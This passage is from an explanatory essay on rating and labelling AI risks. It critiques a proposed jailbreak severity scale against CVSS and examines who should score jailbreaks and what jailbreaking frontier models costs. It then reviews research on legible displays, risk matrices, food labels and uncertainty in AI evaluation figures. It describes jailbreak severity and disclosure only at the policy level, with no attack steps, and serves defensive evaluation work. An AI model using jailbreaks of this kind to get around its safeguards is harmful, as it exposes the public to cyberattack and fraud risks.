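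Log4Shell still scores 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, because CVSS rates the flaw and an unpatched server is as exposed as it ever was. CJS instead rates what an attacker gains from the jailbreak at the time of the assessment. This is sensible, but a CJS level can go out of date even if the model and its safeguards don't change. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks for Fable would become less severe. Each CJS level therefore needs a date, and ideally a list of the tools the rater used for comparison.

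### Adding ordinal ratings

Ratings from 0 to 4 are ordinal, so they give an order but not the size of the steps. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 0 to 1. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well, so a sum of ratings can depend on which numbers were chosen.

When a severity score is the sum of ratings on several axes, which jailbreak a developer should fix first can depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. On an invented scale with four axes that each run from 0 to 4, jailbreak A gets 4, 1, 1 and 1, and jailbreak B gets 2 on every axis. B ranks as worse, with 8 points to A's 7. If the designer relabels the five ratings 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, their order stays the same, but A now ranks as worse, with 11 points to B's 8.

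Spring and colleagues made a similar objection to CVSS version 3.0, which turned ordered categories into precise-looking numbers with a formula that its documentation didn't justify. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the distinction between ordinal and other scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He accepted that averaging ordinal ratings breaks the rules, but observed that it often gives useful results.

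Robyn Dawes (1979) found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes, such as students' later success, better than experts do. Dawes could check the predictions against what happened to the students, but nobody has a comparable record of the damage done by jailbreaks.

As with the weights of the Systemic Risk Index, the labels don't matter when one jailbreak is worse than another on every axis. Jailbreaks that are bad in different ways are harder to compare, and those are the cases where people most need a scale.

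FIRST partly solved this problem for CVSS version 4.0. It sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from the groups, and used their answers to put the groups in order. The same exercise would be much easier for jailbreaks, because a scale with four axes and five ratings on each has only 625 combinations. The result would still depend on opinion, but the opinions would be about whole jailbreaks, which experts can discuss, and the scale would not need an assumption about the size of each step.

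The stop rule can also turn a one-point disagreement about capability gain into a large difference in level. On the invented scale, a public, easy and universal jailbreak gets 12 points from the last three axes. A rater who gives it 0 for capability gain stops scoring and puts it in the lowest level, while a rater who gives it 1 reaches 13 points out of 16 and presumably puts it in the highest level or the one below. Anthropic and the government seem to have differed on this axis in June, and CVSS users differ by at least one step often enough to make this a serious weakness. A designer could reduce it by capping the level, for example by keeping any jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 at Low or below unless a rater invokes the fourth step.

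### Whether the levels are exponential

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. This exponential scale would also best justify adding the ratings. If every step on an axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor, adding ratings is equivalent to multiplying harms, just as adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying numbers.

A plain sum of the axis scores works only if one step multiplies harm by the same factor on every axis. Suppose one step of capability gain multiplies harm by 10, while one step of discoverability only doubles it. Jailbreak C scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for discoverability, jailbreak D scores 1 and 4, and they score the same on the other two axes. D ranks higher because it has 5 points on these two axes and C has 4. But C's relative harm is 10³ × 2 = 2,000 and D's is 10 × 2⁴ = 160, so C is 12.5 times as harmful.

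Anthropic calls its draft scale "logarithmic in spirit" but gives no measurements to show that the steps are equal or that each level is several times worse than the last. Some of the axes could be based on measurements. Testers can record how many hours a practised user needs to turn a jailbreak into an attack, and they can compare how long experts take to finish a hacking task with and without the jailbroken model. They can also estimate what it costs to find a jailbreak, as FAR.AI did. Its lower limit of $14,000 for Fable 5 is about 240 times its $58 for Grok 4.5, or roughly five steps if each step triples the cost. Breadth is harder to measure because someone has to decide what counts as a distinct task.

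A CJS-4 is worse than a CJS-2, but until somebody does this work, readers shouldn't do arithmetic with the levels. For example, a regulator would have no basis for counting two CJS-3 findings as equal to one CJS-4.

The harm also depends on where the model runs, which none of the four axes covers. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems without supervision. CVSS has optional fields for the user's environment, but most organisations never filled them in, and the newsletter predicts the same will happen with jailbreaks. An operator would have to start from the CJS level and adjust it for what its own system can reach.

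### Who should do the scoring

According to Anthropic's account of the June incident, weaker models could do everything the jailbroken Fable had done. If so, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak that took Fable offline was CJS-0. That conclusion may be correct, but Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself, helped draft the scale and had a product off the market.

The level also determines how much work the developer has to do. Anthropic plans to base its response on the scale and to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. The rule against lowering a level limits the developer's discretion at the last step, but the developer can still get a lower level by choosing lower ratings at the start.

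People who report jailbreaks already complain about this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, which he leads and which tests models for many developers. The developers listen, he writes, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act.

CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Rating capability gain requires testing across the industry, and no single developer is well placed to test its competitors' models. CNAS also proposes its own four axes.

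| CNAS | Closest CJS axis | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks: how dangerous the content is | Capability gain | Covers all kinds of severe harm, whereas CJS covers only cyberattacks |
| Universality: one prompt, one domain or several | Breadth | Counts domains such as biology as well as tasks |
| Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability | Includes part of what CJS counts as ease of weaponization |
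| Depth: one exchange, a long conversation or extended work as an agent | None | Separates a single bad answer from a whole attack |

The CNAS proposal does not assign points or add them up, so it avoids the problems of adding ordinal ratings but leaves more to officials' judgement. Those officials may not be neutral. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June restrictions, so a low score from CAISI would have suggested that the department had overreacted.

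It would be safer for the developer, the person who reported the jailbreak and a government tester to score the jailbreak separately and publish all their ratings. They would need a string like CVSS's, because "CJS-2" alone doesn't show where they differ. A made-up example might read CJS-2/G1/B2/W3/D1, with one letter for each axis and a mark if somebody raised the level by judgement. In June, such strings might have narrowed the argument to the capability gain, which the parties could then have tested.

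In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of the four CJS axes. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had worked on the CJS draft, so the Forum's proposal adds the backing of Meta and OpenAI.

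That helps a scale meant as a common language. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all the members already name advanced cyberattacks as a key risk in their published safety frameworks, although they find it difficult to set thresholds. But every member develops AI, so the Forum's ownership doesn't settle who should score a member's own model. Resilient Cyber would prefer an organisation with a wider membership, such as the software security group OWASP, which is working on a rival scoring system called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and the National Security Agency.

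The Forum also does not include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. A scale that only its members applied would therefore not cover Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

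## How much a small display can carry

A string such as CJS-2/G1/B2/W3/D1 fits five ratings into 17 characters, but someone who has never seen the scale can't understand any of them. The word "Medium" gives only one fact, but almost everyone understands it. Each added fact helps the readers who need it but slows down everyone else.

Information density is the number of separate facts a display carries for its size, such as facts per square centimetre on a printed label or per character in a line of text. Legibility is how quickly and correctly the intended reader can extract those facts. Researchers measure it by both reading time and error rate, because people can read a display quickly and get it wrong.

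Suppose one label carries 4 facts and readers get each of them right 95 per cent of the time, while a denser label carries 12 facts and readers get each right 70 per cent of the time. On average, a reader of the denser label gets 8.4 facts right instead of 3.8, but she also gets 3.6 wrong instead of 0.2, and she can't tell which. If her decision depends on a single fact that both labels carry, she is better off with the shorter label.

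### Which shapes people read accurately

A designer can show the same failure rate as a bar, a slice of a pie, a circle or a shade of red. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked such forms by how accurately people should be able to judge the numbers behind them:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along separate, identical scales
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
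5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

Cleveland and McGill tested the upper part of the ranking in two experiments, each with 51 usable participants. In the first, people looked at 50 bar charts and judged what percentage the smaller of two marked bars or segments was of the larger. People could compare the positions of the tops when both marks rose from the same baseline, but they had to compare lengths when the marks were segments higher up in stacked bars. Their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they compared lengths. In the second experiment, people made errors about twice as large with pie charts, where they had to judge angles, as with bar charts of the same numbers. Very large errors were more than five times as common for lengths as for positions, and more than seven times as common for angles. People with technical jobs were no more accurate than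 people without them, so an issuer can't assume that expert readers will cope with a poor chart.

A follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, compared six kinds of judgement and ranked area last, behind length, angle and slope. These results count against several popular designs for risk displays. Readers have to judge an angle on a dial and an area in a bubble chart, and a map in shades of red uses the form at the bottom of the ranking. Four bars on one baseline would show a buyer fairly accurately that Tern 2 fails on fraud about four times as often as on cyberattacks. Printed percentages would be more exact. Cleveland and McGill accept that a table is better if the reader wants only exact numbers, but say that graphs are useful for seeing patterns.

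A plain frame can make a bar easier to read. By Weber's law of perception, people notice a difference in length only if it is large enough relative to the length itself. Bars for safety scores of 93 and 96 differ by about 3 per cent, which is hard to see. If the designer draws a frame up to 100 around each bar, the empty parts are 7 and 4 units long, so one is 75 per cent longer than the other. A frame would help with AI safety scores because they often cluster near the top of the scale. Plotting the failure rate instead of the success rate would have the same effect.

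### Shrinking a chart

The best-known advocate of dense displays is Edward Tufte, an American statistician who writes about graphic design. He advises designers to maximise data density, the number of data marks per unit of chart area. He argues that people can see a great deal of detail in a small space and compare things more easily when everything is in view at once. If a dense display is confusing, he blames the design, not the amount of data. He also promoted sparklines, charts the size of a word.

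In *Sizing the Horizon*, Heer, Kong and Agrawala (2009) tested how quickly and accurately people read horizon graphs, which save space by cutting a line chart into horizontal bands and overlaying them, with stronger colours for higher values. Eighteen engineering students looked at pairs of these graphs, each 40 pixels high, and estimated the difference between two marked points on a scale from −100 to 100. Their average error was about 4 units with two or three bands and 5.6 with four. They took 2.9 seconds longer with three bands than with two, and a further 1.9 seconds with four. Some complained that remembering the bands and doing the arithmetic was tiring.

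In a second experiment, 30 students read charts at heights of 48, 24, 12 and 6 pixels. They answered roughly a second faster at 24 pixels, about 7 millimetres on their screens, than at 48, with comparable accuracy. Flipping negative values upwards in a different colour halved the chart's height without reducing speed or accuracy. Below 24 pixels, errors in ordinary line charts grew with each halving of the height. Layering two bands reduced the errors at the smallest sizes, but readers needed about two seconds more.

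Tufte's advice therefore holds only above a certain size. Many charts could be half as tall without any loss, but below that size readers make more mistakes or take longer. The participants were also students who had practised until their performance was steady, whereas few people would practise reading a safety label.

The students correctly identified the higher of the two points at least 98 per cent of the time in the main experiment, and at least 96 per cent in a follow-up with charts as small as 2 pixels high. A tiny chart would be enough for an operator who wants to know whether Tern's failure rate is higher than it was last week. A regulator who needs to know how far the rate is above a legal limit should get the number.

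### Symbols that carry several values

A glyph is a small symbol that shows several values at once, such as a star in which the length of each ray stands for one rating. A glyph could fit ratings for cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and self-harm into one corner of a label, but Hsieh, Zavatsky and Chen (2023) point out in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Aiding Glyph Design* that people read values from small glyphs with low precision. When there are many values to show, the designer has to decide which ones get the shapes that people read best.

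Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Studies on Data Glyphs*, collected 64 papers with experiments on such symbols. Seven varied the number of glyphs on screen, and in all seven, people did worse as the number rose. Several of these seven tested cartoon faces, in which features such as the length of the nose stand for data. Participants had to search through the faces one by one, although designers had hoped that people would spot an unusual face at a glance, as they seem to do with real ones. A buyer comparing 40 chatbots by their glyphs would probably also have to search one by one.

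Adding values to each glyph also made people less accurate, although only four papers tested this and the effect was smaller for some designs. In one experiment, people looked up single values in glyphs that carried either 24 or 96 values. With 96 values, performance fell sharply for star-shaped glyphs but stayed stable for a simple line. Straight layouts with a common baseline did well in several experiments, as Cleveland and McGill's ranking would predict.

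In experiments, glyphs were easier to understand when they resembled what they represented. People answered questions about cars more accurately with car-shaped glyphs, in which a bigger bonnet meant more horsepower, than with faces. In another experiment, untrained people could match faces to psychiatric conditions because the expressions suited the conditions. But there is no obvious picture for a risk such as a chatbot helping with fraud. A padlock or shield would be familiar, but readers might take it as a seal of approval.

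Fuchs and colleagues could not name a best glyph, because rankings changed with the task and with small details of the drawing. Participants' preferences also didn't always match their performance. An issuer therefore has to test its own label, and should ask people what it means rather than whether they like it.

### Pass marks for safety symbols

Makers of industrial warning signs already have a test of this kind. The American standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, requires at least 85 per cent of a sample of at least 50 people to understand the symbol. No more than 5 per cent may make a "critical confusion", which is reading the symbol as the opposite of its intended meaning or in another way that could put them in danger. An older international criterion required only 67 per cent correct answers.

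The limit on critical confusions matters because some misunderstandings are much worse than ignorance. Packages of an acne drug that causes birth defects carried a crossed-out picture of a pregnant woman, and some women thought it meant the drug was a contraceptive. Numbered AI hazard levels could cause a similar mistake. If level 1 is the most dangerous, as it is for American nuclear facilities, a reader who assumes it is the safest has made a critical confusion.

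Fifty people is a small sample for such a test. A symbol passes if at least 43 of them understand it and no more than 2 critically confuse it. A symbol that only 80 per cent of the public understand still has a 19 per cent chance of meeting the comprehension requirement, and one that 10 per cent critically confuse has an 11 per cent chance of meeting the confusion requirement. An issuer could easily afford a larger test for a label that millions of people will see.

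A representative sample would also include colour-blind people. About one man in 12 and one woman in 200 of northern European descent have trouble telling red from green, the two most important colours on a traffic light. In a control room with 20 men of that descent, the chance that at least one is colour-blind is 1 − (11/12)^20, or about 82 per cent.

Designers can solve this by giving each level a second cue. The coloured arrows on the EU's energy label, for example, also carry letters and differ in length. A second cue can help other readers too. In one experiment that Fuchs and colleagues reviewed, people did better when several features of a face showed the same value. Using shades of a single colour is riskier. In another experiment, people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map showed risk levels by transparency. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) follows up that experiment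 and reports evidence that people take darker to mean more.

### How people read risk matrices

Cox found mathematical faults in risk matrices, but for a long time hardly anyone tested whether people could read them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with members of the British public. They used the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, in which each band is five times as likely as the one below.

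In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw imaginary flood risks in one of four forms: an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. Every group averaged fewer than half the questions right, with scores of 7.6 for the ordinary matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.75 for growing cells and 7.2 for the text. Only the group with growing cells did significantly better than the text group, and the difference was small.

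The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the scales. Half the participants saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and the others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each level was five times as great as the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of the levels appeared in a separate key or in the display itself. The table gives average scores out of 18.

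| Labels | Explanation | Ordinary matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | In the display | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | In the display | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

Changing the labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, far more than any change to the grid did. With the new labels and a separate key, people who read plain text did at least as well as people who saw a matrix. The new labels also helped with questions that people couldn't answer just by reading the scale. But each display showed only one or two risks, and a matrix might have a larger advantage over text when there are a dozen.

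Anthropic's CJS scale numbers its levels 0 to 4 even though each should be several times as serious as the last, so many readers will probably take a CJS-4 to be twice as bad as a CJS-2. Labels such as 1, 5 and 25 would correct that impression but imply measurements that nobody has made. Sutherland and colleagues raise the same objection to their own labels, although they think vague words do more harm. Until someone measures the steps, an issuer could print "each level is several times worse than the one below" next to the scale, but the experiment suggests that many readers will forget it.

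Most risk matrices also use colour. In workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green usually means that a risk is tolerable, red that it is not, and yellow that it should be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, where Sutherland and colleagues worked, found that coloured cells bias decisions. People preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference. For example, a manager might pay to move a small risk from yellow to green instead of making a larger cut to a risk that stays red. The centre advises against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

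That advice suits a regulator's comparison table. It suits an operator's display less well if each colour comes with an instruction, because the operator is then supposed to act at the border between two colours.

### Coded messages in aviation

Pilots have used dense codes for decades. Airports issue a routine weather report, called a METAR, whose format dates from the time of slow teleprinters. An invented example for San Francisco reads:

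KSFO 140656Z 29016G25KT 3SM -RA BR BKN008 OVC015 12/11 A2987

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KSFO | San Francisco International Airport |
| 140656Z | 14th of the month, 06:56 universal time |
| 29016G25KT | Wind from 290 degrees at 16 knots, with gusts of 25 |
| 3SM | Visibility of 3 miles |
| -RA BR | Light rain and mist |
| BKN008 OVC015 | Broken cloud at 800 feet, complete cover at 1,500 feet |
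| 12/11 | Temperature 12°C, dew point 11°C |
| A2987 | Air pressure of 29.87 inches of mercury |

The weather report gives 16 facts in 60 characters, compared with about 250 in plain English. Every item has a fixed place, so an experienced pilot can go straight to the cloud height. She also knows that fog may form, because the temperature is close to the dew point. A beginner has to memorise abbreviations such as BR for mist, from the French "brume".

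Even licensed pilots have trouble with weather information. Elizabeth Blickensderfer and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University gave 204 private and other non-airline pilots a 95-question test on weather theory, maps, forecasts and coded reports, and the pilots got about 42 per cent of the questions wrong. The test didn't compare coded reports with the same reports in plain words, so it can't show how many of the errors came from the code. It does show that training and a licence don't guarantee that people can read a specialist display, which matters for anyone planning to teach operators an AI severity code in a short session.

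A display can also fail even when readers understand every line. Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four other airliners were waiting. It descended to about 60 feet above the ground before climbing away. One of the airport's two parallel runways was closed and dark, so the crew mistook the open runway for the closed one and the taxiway for the open one.

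The pilots had received a notice of the closure on page 8 of a 27-page package and again in a message during the flight. The captain told the National Transportation Safety Board that he had seen the information, but he didn't remember it when he needed it. The first officer couldn't recall reading the notice. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called such notices a bunch of garbage that nobody pays attention to. The board concluded that the way the airline presented the notice did not convey its importance.

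The board also blamed other factors, including fatigue and the crew's failure to set up an instrument that would have shown they were off course, so a better notice might not have been enough. But the case shows a limit of measuring legibility one item at a time. A tester who showed pilots only the closure notice would have found that they understood it. In the package, it appeared among many notices that had no bearing on the landing, and the most serious hazard was not put first. An AI label with 30 equally prominent ratings would have the same problem.

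### What food label trials found

Food labels offer the best evidence on how many ratings to print, because researchers can test them on thousands of people who are all familiar with shopping. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a front-of-package box that rates saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high. Researchers have since compared it with other designs. The table shows the main types of design and how each would look for Tern 2.

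| Type of label | On food | On Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | A mark on a scale from least to most healthy | C |
| A rating for each item | Saturated fat low, sodium low, added sugars high | Cyber B, biology B, fraud D, self-harm C |
| Warnings only | High in added sugars | High risk: fraud |

Huang, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Proposed Front-of-Package Label*, tested six labels on more than 5,000 people who do most of their household's grocery shopping. Each participant saw one kind of label and was asked to pick the healthier of two products. A detailed box like the FDA's was the least helpful label for people who knew little about nutrition. They did 12 to 13 percentage points worse with it than people who knew a lot, compared with about 3 points worse with labels that placed each food on a single scale from least to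 most healthy.

The task somewhat favoured the overall rating. A shopper asked which product is healthier can read the answer directly from a scale of healthiness, but with the box has to weigh sugar against salt. Someone whose doctor has told him to avoid salt would need the box.

Brittany Lemmon, Jennifer Falbe and colleagues compared the box with warnings in a trial of more than 13,000 adults, published in *The Lancet Public Health*. According to Nutrition Insight's *Study reveals "high in" nutrition label is more effective than US FDA info box*, people identified healthier choices faster with labels that only said what a product was high in. The box also made some meat and sweets seem healthier than they were. These products got two "lows" and one "high", and Falbe says the two good ratings created a "false health halo". Readers of Tern's row of grades could make the same mistake, since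 two Bs might distract them from the D for fraud.

A label that carries only warnings avoids this, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two products that both have a warning, or two that have none. On an AI label, a missing warning would also be ambiguous, because a buyer couldn't tell whether the chatbot had passed a fraud test or had never been given one. This hardly matters for food, because a laboratory can measure the sugar in any food.

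Both trials mainly tested understanding rather than choice. Anna Grummon, who led the trial with six labels, reports that in her group's earlier research the FDA-style box helped people identify healthier products, but only the single scale led them to buy healthier ones. Price, taste and habit also affect what people buy, just as cost and existing contracts affect which chatbot a hospital chooses. An issuer could therefore show that 90 per cent of buyers understand its grade without showing that any of them will buy a safer system.

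### Short symbols that open into detail

A layered design tries to serve both kinds of reader by showing a short symbol first and letting people open the details behind it. The US government's aviation weather website shows each airport as a coloured dot on a map. The METAR above would produce a red dot, because broken cloud below 1,000 feet means pilots have to fly by instruments. A pilot who clicks the dot gets the full report. Shoppers can scan a code on the EU's energy label to open the product's database entry. An AI label could work the same way, with a letter that opens into four ratings, then the results of each test, then the evidence.

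Most consumers never open the detailed information. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did left too soon to have read more than a small part. Scannable codes on packages add technical obstacles. In Deloitte's 2017 study for the US Department of Agriculture, most shoppers had trouble scanning them.

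Bakos and colleagues found that far too few customers read software terms carefully to keep sellers honest. They were testing some economists' argument that it doesn't matter if most customers skip the terms, because a careful minority is enough. On this argument, if one customer in ten refused to buy software with unfair terms, the company would have a reason to improve the terms for everyone.

The figures for licences may understate how often people would open the evidence behind an AI label. Licences are long, dull and much alike, and a shopper has little to lose by ignoring one. A hospital that buys a chatbot for thousands of patients can pay someone to read the evidence, and a regulator has a duty to read it. But an operator with seconds to act won't open it, and a small firm choosing a chatbot may behave much like the software shoppers.

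An issuer should therefore put any result that could change a reader's decision in the first layer, and use the lower layers for checking and explanation. Tern's overall C hides a D for fraud, which a bank needs to know about before it lets the chatbot talk to customers. Printing "C, fraud D" instead of "C" would take nine more characters.

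## Showing how uncertain a rating is

Tern 2 is rated D for fraud because it failed 22 of 100 requests, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 15 to 31 per cent, so its true grade could be a C. Its B for biological weapons is even less certain, because 4 failures in 100 give an interval of 1.6 to 9.8 per cent, which covers parts of A, B and C. These intervals account only for chance in which requests were chosen, and a rating can be wrong for other reasons too.

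### Four kinds of uncertainty

Sampling error arises because an evaluator tests only some of the requests that people might send. Raters may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and the test may measure something other than the risk the reader cares about. Some risks may have no test.

| Kind | Example for Tern 2 | Inside the 7–13% range? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Another 400 requests would give a slightly different rate | Yes | More requests |
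| Disagreement between raters | A stricter judge counts 56 failures instead of 40 | No | Clearer rules, several judges |
| Doubt whether the test measures the risk | The evaluator invented the fraud requests, and real fraudsters may ask differently | No | Tests closer to real use |
| Absence of testing | Nobody has tested Tern with access to a payment system | No | A test |

With the stricter judge, Tern's failure rate would be 14 per cent, just outside the range on its label. The calculation behind the range is still correct, but it assumes the first judge's verdicts are right.

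A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value 95 per cent of the time if the study were repeated many times. The interval reflects only the sources of error that vary between these imagined repetitions. If each repetition uses new requests but the same judge, the interval covers sampling error alone. If the evaluator has several judges and each repetition also draws a new set of them, the interval includes their disagreement too. No such interval can account for risks that the test left out.

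### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 300 times for help with a nerve agent, and it refuses every time. The label could truthfully print "0%" or "passed". If the chatbot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

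(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer: after n trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

| Trials, all without failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
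|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

Every row of this table could be reported as "0%" or "passed". A chatbot with a 1 per cent failure rate that received 10,000 such requests a year would answer about 100 of them. No failures on all 12,000 of MLCommons' prompts would establish a failure rate below the 0.1 per cent limit for its top grade, but no failures on the 1,000 prompts for a single hazard would not.

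Software that adds margins of error automatically can make the problem worse. The textbook margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when the observed rate is zero, so the program would print "0% ± 0%". The evaluator needs an exact method like the one above. If the 300 requests were only 30 basic requests, each worded in ten ways, the upper limit could be closer to 9.5 per cent.

The 1 per cent is the highest rate consistent with the test result, not a best guess. An evaluator who also knows that a filter blocks every message about nerve agents has good reason to expect a much lower rate. But a buyer who sees only "0%" doesn't know that reasoning. Writing "0 of 300 (up to 1%)" takes 19 characters and gives the buyer both the result and the upper limit.

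### A figure that loses its interval

The time horizon, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete, is probably the best-known AI figure with a published interval. METR (2026) calculates it from about 230 tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. The formula is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026 the longest horizon, about 12 hours, belonged to Claude Opus 4.6. With β at 0.6, which roughly fits the published results, Opus 4.6 would succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours, half of those that take 12 hours and a third of those that take 40.

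Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She works for the organisation that produced the estimate, but she doesn't take it literally. The test contains few very long tasks, and the newest models can already do most of it, so the estimate depends on a handful of results.

More long tasks make the interval narrower. The January revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, the interval shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. But people had timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks (16 per cent), compared with 6 of the earlier 14 (43 per cent), and the other lengths were estimates.

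The interval covers the choice of tasks and the luck of individual attempts. METR lists several things it omits:

- Task lengths are noisy. Four in five human attempts fall within about three times the task's true length in either direction. Correcting for this might cut the horizons of leading models by 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60 per cent.
- The shape of the curve matters. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which would have been a better performance, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.
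- A few tasks have a large influence. Without the tasks that are public, the horizon for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Both alternative figures for Opus 4.6 fall within the published interval, which supports the interval. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November re-analysis, included the uncertainty in human times and found that the intervals widened by only 14 per cent. A consistent error in those times would matter more. If the times were systematically too short or too long by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

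These ranges tend to disappear in news reports. According to METR, the original 2025 chart put the horizon's doubling time at 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The number of months is right, but the doubling applies to the length of tasks, not to quality.

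The newest version of the chart appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) both say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Four months is about 122 days, well below the bottom of the original interval. It is consistent with the January estimate for models released since 2023, which was 131 days with an interval of 107 to 161. The new doubling time that Faisal reports, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is also inside that interval. A reader who sees "four months" followed by "3.6 months" would probably conclude that progress has accelerated, but the two figures are too close to establish that.

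Faisal also reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The article gives no interval or success rate, though it warns that most human times in the new test are estimates. A 40-hour week was already inside the interval for Opus 4.6 in March, so the increase from "12 hours" to "a work week" is less certain than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra may well be much better than Opus 4.6, and testing both models on the same tasks would measure the difference more precisely than comparing their separate intervals. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update ends with "and are getting harder to measure", but the headline about a week's worth of work doesn't mention this difficulty.

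A larger concern than sampling error is that the horizon may not measure what readers think it does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Faisal, the investor Ramez Naam used company data to estimate the length of real workplace tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while those extrapolated from the chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Even the very wide interval for Opus 4.6 extends only to 5.5 times the central figure. Readers are given a figure only for sampling error, which is the smaller problem if Naam is anywhere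 near right.

### Ranges

A range adds six characters to a letter rating, as in "C (B–C)", and can improve decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide each night whether to treat roads against ice. People who saw the probability of freezing along with the forecast temperature made better decisions than people who saw only the temperature. They also lost less trust in the forecasts after some turned out wrong.

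The technical label "95% CI" helps much less. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) gave 120 psychology researchers and 442 students six false statements about an interval. Both groups accepted more than three of the six on average. A strict statistician would object to "probably between 7 and 13 per cent", because a confidence interval isn't quite a statement of probability, but the phrase gives a buyer the information she needs.

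### A second symbol for the strength of evidence

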